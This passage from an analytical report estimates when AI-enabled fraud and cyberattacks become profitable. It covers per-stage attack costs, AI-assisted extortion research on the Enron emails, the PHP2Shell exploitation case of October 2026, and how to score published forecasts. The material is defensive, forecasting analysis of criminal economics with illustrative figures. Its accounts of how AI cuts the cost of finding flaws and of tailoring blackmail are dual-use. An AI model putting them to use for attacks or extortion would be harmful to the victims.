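The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index comes closest to the data the price method needs, because it records past prices and stocks. But a price can rise because more people want fake accounts or because governments make them harder to supply. Britain banned SIM farms in April 2025, and vendors stopped selling Russian verifications that September after a new law in Russia. To separate these causes, a forecaster would need to compare a country facing an election with similar countries that aren't, and exclude any that had just changed their rules.

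Researchers could count the conversations directly by asking a representative panel of volunteers, before each election, to share the political messages they get from strangers. The volunteers wouldn't have to guess which messages came from AI, because researchers could look for the same arguments, accounts and reply times across many people's messages. They could also record how often anyone replied. A rising reply rate would be the clearest warning, because it would mean that senders were spending less to get each person's attention.

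## Applying the method to AI-enabled cyber misuse

AI makes political messages cheap to produce, but a campaign still has to pay to get people's attention. Breaking into a company's computers involves more separate costs, and AI lowers some of them much faster than others. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the cost of each step before adding them up to get the cost of an attempt.

### An intrusion as a chain of costs

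*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides an attack into seven standard stages. The attacker studies the target, prepares malicious software, delivers it, uses a flaw to get in, installs something that keeps the access open, directs the hijacked machines from outside, and finally carries out the attack's goal, such as stealing or encrypting files. The researchers argue that the main danger from AI is a sharp fall in the cost of stages that used to take experts a long time.

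To track that cost, they propose something like a consumer price index, with a "basket" of seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and denial of service (flooding a website with traffic until it fails). They chose the seven by drawing on more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks. Incident records and expert interviews show which stages hold attackers up most, and tests then measure how much time, skill and effort AI saves at those stages.

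A cheaper stage lowers the total only in proportion to its share of the cost. Suppose a gang tries to break into 100 companies and hold their data to ransom. These figures are invented:

| Stage | Cost per company | Companies that reach it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | $50 | 100 | $5,000 |
| Preparing the software | $40 | 100 | $4,000 |
| Delivering it | $10 | 100 | $1,000 |
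| Getting in | $200 | 50 | $10,000 |
| Keeping access | $500 | 10 | $5,000 |
| Directing the machines | $500 | 10 | $5,000 |
| Taking data, bargaining, getting paid | $7,000 | 10 | $70,000 |

The gang spends $100,000, or $1,000 per attempt. If AI made studying the targets free, an attempt would still cost $950. If AI made the first six stages free, an attempt would still cost $700, because most of the money goes on the last stage.

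AI can also help more attempts succeed. If the gang got into 20 companies instead of 10 without spending more on getting in, it would pay for the last three stages twice as often, and the price per attempt would rise from $1,000 to $1,800. But the cost of each break-in would fall from $10,000 to $9,000. If a break-in brings in $9,500 on average, the gang would go from a loss to a profit, and a forecaster who watched only the price per attempt would wrongly conclude that the attacks had become less profitable.

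Rodriguez and colleagues ran their tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is now several generations old. It solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges, including four of the eight easy ones and one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. It also showed promise at studying targets, avoiding detection and keeping access, skills that most evaluations neglected.

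Criminals have since used AI at several stages at once. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, describes a Chinese-speaking cybercrime group it discovered in early 2026. The group used AI to study targets, break in, check its tools and keep access, and Talos judges that this reduced the expertise the group needed. The total cost would fall far only if the expensive last stage in the table also became cheaper.

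### Little-used software and tailored extortion

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, set out a simple model of criminal profit:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and making it usable

The last term is a fixed cost, which explains why criminals prefer popular software. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to find than one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. In this invented example, the gang reaches a tenth of the users and makes $2 from each.

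| | Popular program | Little-used program, human search | Little-used program, AI search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Income from victims | $2 million | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of the flaw | $500,000 | $20,000 | $500 |
| Result | $1.5 million profit | $18,000 loss | $1,500 profit |

With AI, a thousand little-used programs would earn the gang as much as the popular one. Florêncio and Herley argued that people get some protection from being careless in different ways, and cheap AI therefore weakens that protection. Some of it remains because the gang also has to find each program's users and adapt its tools to them. If that cost another $1,500 per program, the gang would make no profit.

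Carlini and colleagues found that 2025 models could already find and exploit simple flaws in software with few users, though not in the best-protected systems. They also argue that AI's mistakes matter little here, since an attack that fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of its value. The argument holds when a failed attempt costs almost nothing and doesn't alert anyone.

AI could also raise the profit per victim. Ransomware attackers usually make the same threat to every victim, because reading each victim's files to find the most damaging secret would take too much labour. To test whether AI could do this reading, Carlini and colleagues used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

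A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords in the emails, and nearly a third of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found over 600, and less than 5% of what it flagged was wrong. The model also found, without human help, that an executive was having an affair with another employee. The conventional scan cost $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. The researchers calculated that the extra passwords justified the extra cost if each was worth more than 40 cents.

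The AI costs between 40 and 67 cents per employee. A person who spent ten seconds on each email would need nearly 1,400 hours, or about $28 per employee at $3 an hour. AI therefore made the reading at least 40 times cheaper, and the price has probably fallen since. If it fell as fast as prices for hard tasks, which drop fivefold to tenfold a year, the total of $60 to $100 would have become $6 to $20 a year later. At the 1.7-fold yearly drop for the easiest tasks, it would have become $35 to $59.

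These costs exclude the break-in, since the researchers already had the emails. Nobody knows how many mailboxes hold a secret that the owner would pay to protect, or how many owners would pay. If a gang kept $500 from each victim who paid, one paying victim in about every 750 mailboxes would cover the cost of reading them, at 67 cents per mailbox. The gang would also have to cover the costs of breaking in, bargaining and collecting the money. Carlini and colleagues considered some of their attacks too expensive to scale widely in 2025, but expected falling prices to change that.

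### A model of actors, attempts, success and damage

The cost of one attack is not enough to forecast harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each model estimates harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

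The researchers took the inputs for the world without AI from threat intelligence and past cases, and one expert checked each model. To estimate what AI adds, they asked how each quantity would change as AI scored higher on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts answered for one kind of attack, in two rounds separated by a discussion. For the other kinds, language models were used in place of experts, and one person looked for implausible answers. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the resulting ranges to produce a range for the total harm.

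In seven of the nine models, the AI of 2025 raised the expected harm. An AI that could do every task in the two benchmarks would raise it further. No single quantity accounted for most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Most of those figures come from simulated experts, who gave lower estimates of total harm than human experts did in the one case where both answered.

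Keeping the four quantities apart allows for cases in which attacks become rarer while harm grows. The figures here are invented:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 20 | 15 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Total attempts | 1,000 | 900 |
| Total damage | $50 million | $108 million |

A gang might make fewer attempts because AI lets it attack larger and better-defended companies, which take longer to attack but pay more. A forecaster who counted only attempts would report a 10% fall in attempts in a year when the damage more than doubled. Murray and colleagues measure the ability to attack such companies separately and call it "target uplift".

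The human experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Some of that is unavoidable, since a probability can't exceed 100% and a number of attackers has no such limit. But the price method is supposed to predict the number of attackers and how often they try, and the model derives both from benchmark scores rather than costs. A forecaster could instead estimate how many gangs would make a profit at a given price.

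The sources also differ on which stages of an attack AI helps most. Rodriguez and colleagues pointed to studying the target, avoiding detection and keeping access, while Murray and colleagues' models show the largest gains in getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage. The earlier result comes from tests of a single model and the later one from estimates, so neither establishes where the cost will fall first.

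### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released an emergency fix for two flaws that let a stranger run code on a server. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, were among several that researchers had recently found with AI. If AI was making cyberattacks cheap, this was a likely time for a mass break-in.

Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell surged immediately after the announcement. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempt to 17 October, four days before the fix. According to the head of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected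 to exploit’, BSI says*). Yet German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen a successful attempt.

CrowdSec, whose software blocks attacks on its customers' servers, recorded 10,073 attempts to exploit the flaw from 1,187 internet addresses in the first five days (*PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026). On the Thursday, 405 addresses arrived within five hours, and 72% of them had recently attacked React2Shell, an earlier flaw. CrowdSec concluded that they were one existing fleet of machines switching targets. The fleet did not return, and new addresses then levelled off at about 130 a day. Half of all the addresses sent only one request, although every known method needs several.

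By 26 October, the only confirmed successful attacks were on decoy servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful attacks on decoys that a researcher had set up to be easier to attack. A security firm had linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim two days later.

Soon afterwards, Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported that the security company GreyNoise had seen six successful attacks and that another company, Dream, had found 24 hacked firewalls (devices that guard the edge of a network). Dream suspects a Chinese group, which narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets. Most of these attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, so a forecaster who stopped checking on the 26th would have missed break-ins that had already happened. Arghire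 (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, found that as of 30 October no site running WordPress, the popular website software, had been hacked through the bug.

The React2Shell flaw of December 2025 illustrates a mass break-in. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attacks using it worked nearly every time against servers with default settings. Later that month, Tech Newsday's *Over 59,000 Next.js servers hacked in 48 hours in credential-theft campaign* (2025) described a campaign against Next.js, web software that the flaw affects.

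| | React2Shell, December 2025 | PHP2Shell, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public attack code on default settings | Works nearly every time | Does not work |
| Attacking addresses | Up 27-fold between day 2 and day 6 | About 130 new ones a day from day 3 to day 5 |
| Known break-ins | Over 59,000 servers in one campaign, probably through this flaw | 24 firewalls and six other successes by 29 October |

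The companies that monitored the PHP attacks saw different trends. While CrowdSec's count of new addresses was flat, decoys run by the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab recorded their busiest hour on 26 October, with more than 5,100 requests. The decoys received over 80 requests per address, compared with fewer than nine on CrowdSec's network. CrowdSec blocked the attacks it detected, which may have discouraged attackers from trying again.

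### Why no mass break-in followed

Fast patching protected many servers. The flaws set off patching worldwide, according to *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026), and some Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. Sanabria, a security practitioner, hoped the alarm had gotten security teams the support they needed to patch quickly. But over 22.6 million exposed systems were still potentially affected at the end of October, and many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. Patching also can't explain why millions of attempts failed on the first day, before most owners had time to patch.

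A better explanation is that reliable attacks were hard to build. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit". Hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared online, but very few were genuine, and none worked reliably against a default installation. Two security firms, Calif and Trail of Bits, had working attacks but did not publish them. Trail of Bits said its attack worked against ordinary production servers.

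Limits on access to AI did much less. Dream found traces of Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi in the firewall campaign, so the attackers had both American and Chinese tools. Open-weight models also usually match closed ones on cyber tasks within months. Most attackers lacked a working attack, and the few people who had one kept it private. That protection may not last, because Sanabria expected others to reproduce the two firms' success eventually.

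Lack of profit alone is a weaker explanation. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that people who run networks of hijacked devices were also trying, which they probably wouldn't have done if a hijacked server had no value to them. But attempts that never work earn nothing, however valuable the server. The operators of the fleet that left after five hours may have concluded that their attempts would earn nothing.

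The firewall campaign also suggests who will pay for a difficult attack. The attackers built a version for one type of firewall and combined it with a second flaw. If that work cost $48,000 (an invented figure), each of the 24 firewalls cost them $2,000. A spy might well pay that for a way into a government network, but a spammer used to buying infected home computers for a few cents each would not. The attackers only left themselves a way back into 22 of the firewalls, and concentrated on the two that belonged to a target linked to the US government. One of those two crashed and never came back online, so a failure can hurt an attacker more than Carlini and colleagues' simple percentage allows.

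AI had lowered the cost of finding the flaw, but turning it into an attack that worked on millions of differently configured servers remained expensive. A forecaster who predicted a mass break-in within days because AI could find serious flaws cheaply would have been wrong. For React2Shell, a widely effective attack was easy to build from the start. A forecaster should therefore ask first whether an attack works on default settings, which security firms can usually establish within days. CrowdSec listed a reliable public attack as the first sign that would change its assessment.

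The answer could still change. Sanabria cites research suggesting that the code posted online does not reliably indicate what criminals have in private. As late as 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests that no mass break-in had followed in November.

### What defenders pay

Developers can buy the same AI and, like the gang in the earlier example, search a little-used program for $500, then fix any flaws they find. But the gang expects $2,000 from its search, while a volunteer who maintains the program earns nothing from the same work. Little-used software may therefore stay exposed even when a search costs both sides the same.

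Finding a flaw is also only one stage of defence. Sandle (2026), in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity’s new AI paradox*, argues that it is becoming easier to find flaws than to fix them. Here are some invented costs for one flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations use:

| Stage | Cost |
|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | $20,000 |
| Writing and testing the fix | $5,000 |
| Installing it, at $100 per organisation | $1,000,000 |

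If AI made the first two stages free, the total would fall by only 2.4%. If AI also found ten flaws instead of one, and each needed its own update, the organisations would spend $10 million on installation. Developers can reduce this cost by fixing several flaws in one update, as PHP did with its two. AI also adds to the developers' work, as the curl maintainers have found.

Defence takes the least effort when one person's work protects everyone. If a developer finds a flaw before releasing the program, nobody has to install a fix. A security company can also block an attack for all its customers at once, which gives them time to fix the flaw but doesn't remove it. CrowdSec's rule against the PHP attacks went live 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP's own fix, and within five days it had blocked attempts at 771 organisations.

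Old equipment is the hardest to protect. Sanabria notes that PHP also runs inside home routers, storage devices and company appliances, some more than a decade old. If the manufacturer no longer issues updates, the owner has to replace the device or disconnect it, and AI makes neither much cheaper. Defenders' costs should therefore fall fastest for new software and slowest for old devices, where an attacker who can build tailored attacks cheaply would gain the most.

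### What the incident counts can show

Three kinds of data seem suited to checking a forecast of cyber misuse: the number of flaws that attackers exploit, the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack, and the number of ransomware victims. The PHP case shows how the first two can mislead.

The US government keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and it added both PHP flaws in the last week of October. Each flaw gets one entry, whether attackers used it to break into 24 firewalls or 59,000 servers. As AI finds more flaws, the catalogue could grow quickly while the number of victims stays flat, in which case its growth would reflect the cost of finding flaws more than the harm.

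The first attempt to exploit the PHP flaw came four days before disclosure, and the first known success came about two days after. The time from disclosure to first attempt has little room left to shrink, so it would hardly reflect any further fall in attackers' costs. The time to the first attack that works on default settings would be a more useful measure. For React2Shell, such an attack came almost immediately, while for PHP none had appeared publicly by late October.

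Counting ransomware victims is a closer measure of the harm, but gangs publish many of the names, usually to put pressure on companies that haven't paid. If AI helped a gang find more damaging secrets, more victims might pay quickly, so the public list could get shorter. The price argument also predicts that tailored extortion will spread first to small firms and private individuals, who seldom appear on such lists. A survey that asked people whether anyone had threatened to reveal their private files would catch more of these cases.

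Counts of hacked servers have a different weakness, because one flaw can dominate a year's total. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws in a year and break into 30, 100, 200, 400 and 59,000 servers. The total is 59,730, but without the largest it would be 730. A doubling rule applied to the total would mostly detect whether the year included a flaw as widely exploited as React2Shell. One such flaw would change the median number of break-ins per flaw, here 200, much less. A lasting doubling of the median would therefore be better evidence that attacks in general had become cheaper.

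## Issuing the forecast and checking it

A projected crossing date becomes a forecast once it is turned into the probability of a take-off by a deadline. The abuse may take years to grow after attempts become profitable, or may never grow, so the forecaster needs three inputs:

chance of take-off = chance that other conditions hold × sum over the years of (chance that the price crosses that year × chance that the lag is short enough)

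Suppose a scam uses AI agents to persuade people to pay a stranger by bank transfer. Each attempt costs $1, the scam breaks even at 5 cents, and the forecaster wants the chance of take-off within three years. If the yearly falls in token prices over the last three years were threefold, fivefold and tenfold, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a 10% chance of reaching 5 cents within one year, 61% within two and 85% within three. A 40% chance that a lasting floor keeps the cost above 5 cents reduces these to 6%, 37% and 51%.

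The forecaster guesses that the lag has a 20% chance of being under six months, 45% of being under 18 months and 60% of being under 30 months. To simplify the sum, the forecaster assumes that each crossing happens in the middle of a year.

| Price crosses in | Chance | Time left | Chance that the lag is short enough | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6% | 30 months | 60% | 3.6% |
| Year 2 | 31% | 18 months | 45% | 14.0% |
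| Year 3 | 14% | 6 months | 20% | 2.8% |
| Later or never | 49% | None | None | 0% |

The products add up to about 20%. If there is a 50% chance both that gangs can find enough money mules and that banks react slowly, the chance of take-off is 10%. Both conditions also affect the break-even price, so the forecaster must count each effect only once. If the two conditions tend to occur together, multiplying their separate chances would also be a mistake.

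| Change to the inputs | Chance of take-off |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Every lag is three months | 26% |
| Every lag is six years | 0% |
| Chance of a lasting floor is 20% | 14% |
| Chance that the other conditions hold is 25% | 5% |
| Chance that the other conditions hold is 80% | 16% |

The lag is the weakest input, since past cases range from under three months at *Clarkesworld* to at least six years for email spam. The forecast should also change as new price data become available. If the price crossed the threshold halfway through year 1, the chance of take-off would rise to 60% × 50%, or 30%.

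Some surges begin while attempts still lose money, as *Clarkesworld*'s did. A 4% chance of such a surge in the 49% of cases where the price hasn't crossed adds two percentage points, which brings the final forecast to 12%. The take-off rule requires volume to stay doubled for another four quarters, so nobody can settle the question until about a year after the deadline.

### Forecasts that depend on a response

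Banks could make this scam less profitable by delaying a customer's first payment to a new recipient. The forecaster might therefore give a 15% chance that the scam becomes mass-scale if banks don't delay first payments and 5% if they do. With a 30% chance that banks act, the overall forecast is 12%.

Now suppose the warning persuades most banks, so the chance that they act rises to 90% and the chance of take-off falls to 6%. If the scam stays rare, critics may call the warning a false alarm, while the forecaster may claim to have prevented a surge. The outcome can't settle the argument, because the chance of no take-off was already 88% in the original forecast.

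Publishing both figures helps if the forecaster defines the response in advance, for example as "Banks holding half of the country's current accounts delay first payments by 24 hours before July 2027." A reviewer then scores the figure for the response that occurred and ignores the other.

The two figures still don't measure how well delays work. Banks are most likely to introduce them where scams are already rising, so take-offs could be more common in countries with delays even if the delays help. Comparing similar banks that introduced delays at different times would be a better test.

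A vague condition can make a forecast impossible to refute. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected AI to expand existing threats unless defenders developed "adequate defenses". A surge in attacks would fit this forecast, but so would the absence of one, because the defences may have been adequate.

### Early signs and false alarms

A sign is useful only if it appears more often before surges than at other times. Suppose renewals of a packaged scam service rise before 60% of surges, but also in 20% of cases where no surge follows. Seeing that rise would increase the forecast probability of a surge from 12% to 29%. If renewals rose as often without a surge as before one, the forecast should stay at 12%.

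| Sign | What it may mean | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal tool gets cheaper | More people can afford to try | The tool no longer works well |
| Sellers offer refunds or take a share of the proceeds | They expect buyers to make money | Sellers don't honour the guarantee |
| More customers renew a packaged service | Beginners are making money | Gangs have moved from a service that closed |
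| Ordinary offenders try again | Their first attempts paid | Better checks link frauds that nobody connected before |
| Complaints rise | There are more victims | The agency added a category or a data source |

Singal (2026), in *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*, reports research by Socure, which sells identity checks. The research suggests that AI is expanding fraud by consumers, who use genuine identities and target more businesses. This would be an important sign, because new offenders can increase the volume of fraud faster than existing gangs can. But a company that counts how many businesses each offender targets will also find more as it signs up more customers, even if offenders' behavior hasn't changed.

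Ordinary offenders were already common in 2025. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Synthetic Identities and Agentic Bots Posing as Human* (2026) lists first-party fraud, in which people deceive a company in their own names, as the most reported type that year. A forecaster therefore learns little from examples of such offenders without a growth rate.

The FBI's new AI label could easily cause a false alarm, because a chart of complaints with that label would jump from zero in 2024 to more than 22,000 in 2025. Charity fraud, also missing from the earlier figures, would seem to start suddenly in the same year, with 662 complaints.

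### How published forecasts have done

In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues considered technology that was plausible within five years, so their forecast ran to February 2023. They expected more attackers, more frequent attacks and a wider range of targets. Their main example was spear phishing (personalised phishing), which AI might make possible on a mass scale, even for attackers who don't speak the target's language.

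Brundage and colleagues were right about the mechanism, since Heiding and colleagues later found that AI made personalised emails far cheaper. But that test came in 2024, and phishing complaints to the FBI fell between 2023 and 2025. In one of the 2018 scenarios, ransomware infects hundreds of millions of devices and tens of millions of people pay €300 each. Nothing similar has happened, but this doesn't count as a miss because Brundage and colleagues said their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts".

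In 2020, University College London published a ranking of 18 AI crimes, based on a 2019 workshop that looked up to 15 years ahead. The 31 participants sorted the crimes by how harmful, profitable and achievable they were, and how hard they would be to stop. Fake audio and video of real people came top, and tailored phishing and large-scale blackmail were also among the six most worrying. The participants placed the crimes on a bell-shaped grid, so some had to rank high even if all were unlikely.

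Participants ranked forgery, including fake music sold under a false name, as the least concerning. Uploads of AI-generated music to Deezer have since surged, and most streams of it in 2025 were fraudulent. This fraud differs somewhat from the crime the participants had in mind, and it may do less harm than blackmail, but the surge suggests that a ranking by concern is a poor guide to which abuse will surge first.

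In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could help raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. It scored each of the FBI's 26 fraud types for AI risk and assumed growth rates under three scenarios. Its stated growth rate of 32% a year would produce only $37 billion, and reaching $40 billion would take 34%. At 34%, losses would have been $22.2 billion in 2025, compared with the FBI's figure of $20.9 billion. Losses grew 26% in 2025 and would now have to grow 38% a year to reach $40 billion by 2027.

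Deloitte also estimated that AI email fraud could cost $11.5 billion by 2027 if criminals adopted AI aggressively. If that is a yearly figure, it looks far too high, because all reported business email compromise cost about $3 billion in 2025. Deloitte separately forecast that losses from payments victims are tricked into making would rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, about 16% a year.

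Experian (2026), a credit and data company, predicted in January that fraud would reach a "tipping point" in 2026 and prompt major conversations about liability for AI agents. It did not say what level of fraud would count as a tipping point. Some of the conversations about liability had already begun. *Consumers lost $12.5 billion to fraud last year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Amazon sued to stop Perplexity's shopping agents late in 2025.

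Experian could have made its forecast testable by using a published series. LexisNexis Risk Solutions measured an 8% rise in global fraud rates in 2025, so one possible threshold for 2026 is a rise of at least 16%. Experian also has its own survey, which found that nearly one in five people had lost money to online fraud in the past year (Apetrei, 2026, *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*).

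BCG, another consulting firm, expects that within one to two years AI agents will be able to run scams that last days or weeks. It estimates that once agents can run scams from start to finish, costs could fall by 90% or more and successful scams and fraud could at least double. Herley's model of an attacker who ranks targets gave a similar result, with 2.4 times as many victims when an attempt became 90% cheaper. BCG gives no date for the doubling. It also assumes that open models trail the best ones by 6–12 months, which is longer than most recent estimates, so banks may have less time to prepare than BCG suggests.

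*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) gives a cyber forecast in three stages. The first, due in November 2026, includes more convincing phishing and faster use of newly published flaws. The PHP case could count for or against the prediction about flaws, because attackers made millions of attempts within a day but almost none worked. Koch expects packaged AI crime services 18 to 36 months after publication. EvilTokens, which sold criminals an AI chatbot with its phishing service, arguably met that description by the summer of 2026. A service that carries out several steps of an attack by itself would be a stricter test.

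| Forecast | Due | Commercial interest | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | February 2023 | Two of 26 authors worked at a security company | Right about the mechanism, too vague on the surge |
| University College London ranking | 2034 | Seven of 31 participants came from the private sector | Not due |
| Deloitte, $40 billion | 2027 losses | Sells advice | Behind the required growth |
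| Experian | End of 2026 | Sells fraud protection | Too vague to score |
| BCG | AI capability by 2028, no date for the doubling | Sells advice to banks | Not due |
| Koch | November 2026 to May 2029 | Independent researcher | First stage too vague to score |

Companies that sell protection or advice benefit from alarming forecasts, but independence doesn't make a forecast testable. Deloitte's forecast is the easiest of the six to check because it gives an amount and a year.

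### Scoring against a simple rival

None of these forecasts gives a probability of a surge, so a reviewer can't apply the usual test, the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the surge happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the surge happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

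In this invented example, one forecaster uses prices. The other extrapolates each abuse's recent growth and uses the size of past errors to estimate the chance of take-off.

| Abuse | Price forecast | Trend forecast | Took off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | No |
| B | 20% | 20% | No |
| C | 70% | 30% | Yes |
| D | 10% | 20% | No |
| E | 40% | 20% | No |
| Brier score | 0.062 | 0.130 | |

The price forecaster wins only because abuse C took off. Otherwise the trend forecaster would have won, 0.050 to 0.142. A fair comparison needs dozens of questions, including many about abuses that nobody expects to surge. Someone who gave all five abuses a 0% chance would score 0.200, and would score even lower if surges were rarer. A low score therefore means little unless it is lower than a simple forecaster's score on the same questions.

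Forecasts of amounts also need to be compared with a simple extrapolation. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2023, and extending that growth gives $41 billion for 2027. Deloitte's forecast of $40 billion is nearly the same, so if it proves right, its analysis of AI will have added almost nothing to what the trend already predicted.

The trend forecaster also has to choose in advance which years to measure growth over. Growth from 2022 to 2023 alone gives a forecast of $27 billion for 2027, while growth from 2020 to 2023 gives more than $53 billion.

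### Errors to look for

A reviewer should first check that the event is clearly defined. "US fraud losses of $40 billion" could refer to several series. For 2025, the FTC reported $15.9 billion and the FBI $20.9 billion, while the Consumer Federation of America estimated $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific. By the federation's estimate, losses had passed $40 billion long before the deadline.

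*The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* describes future crime as typically the "significant emergence" of a new method that current law enforcement or legal systems can capture. Even with this formal definition, a forecaster has to decide how many cases are significant, and an abuse without a category in police records could grow unnoticed.

The next check is whose costs the forecast uses. A forecast based on market prices will give too late a date for abusers who own their tools, as Cutwail's operators did.

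Leaving out the cost floor, by contrast, makes a surge seem closer than it is. In the furniture scam, for example, costs could not fall by BCG's 90% unless accounts got cheaper along with the conversation.

The reviewer should ask for a dated record of the threshold, the assumed income per attempt and the allowed lag, along with any alternatives the forecaster tried. If each of ten independent thresholds has a 10% chance of fitting the past by luck, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fit.
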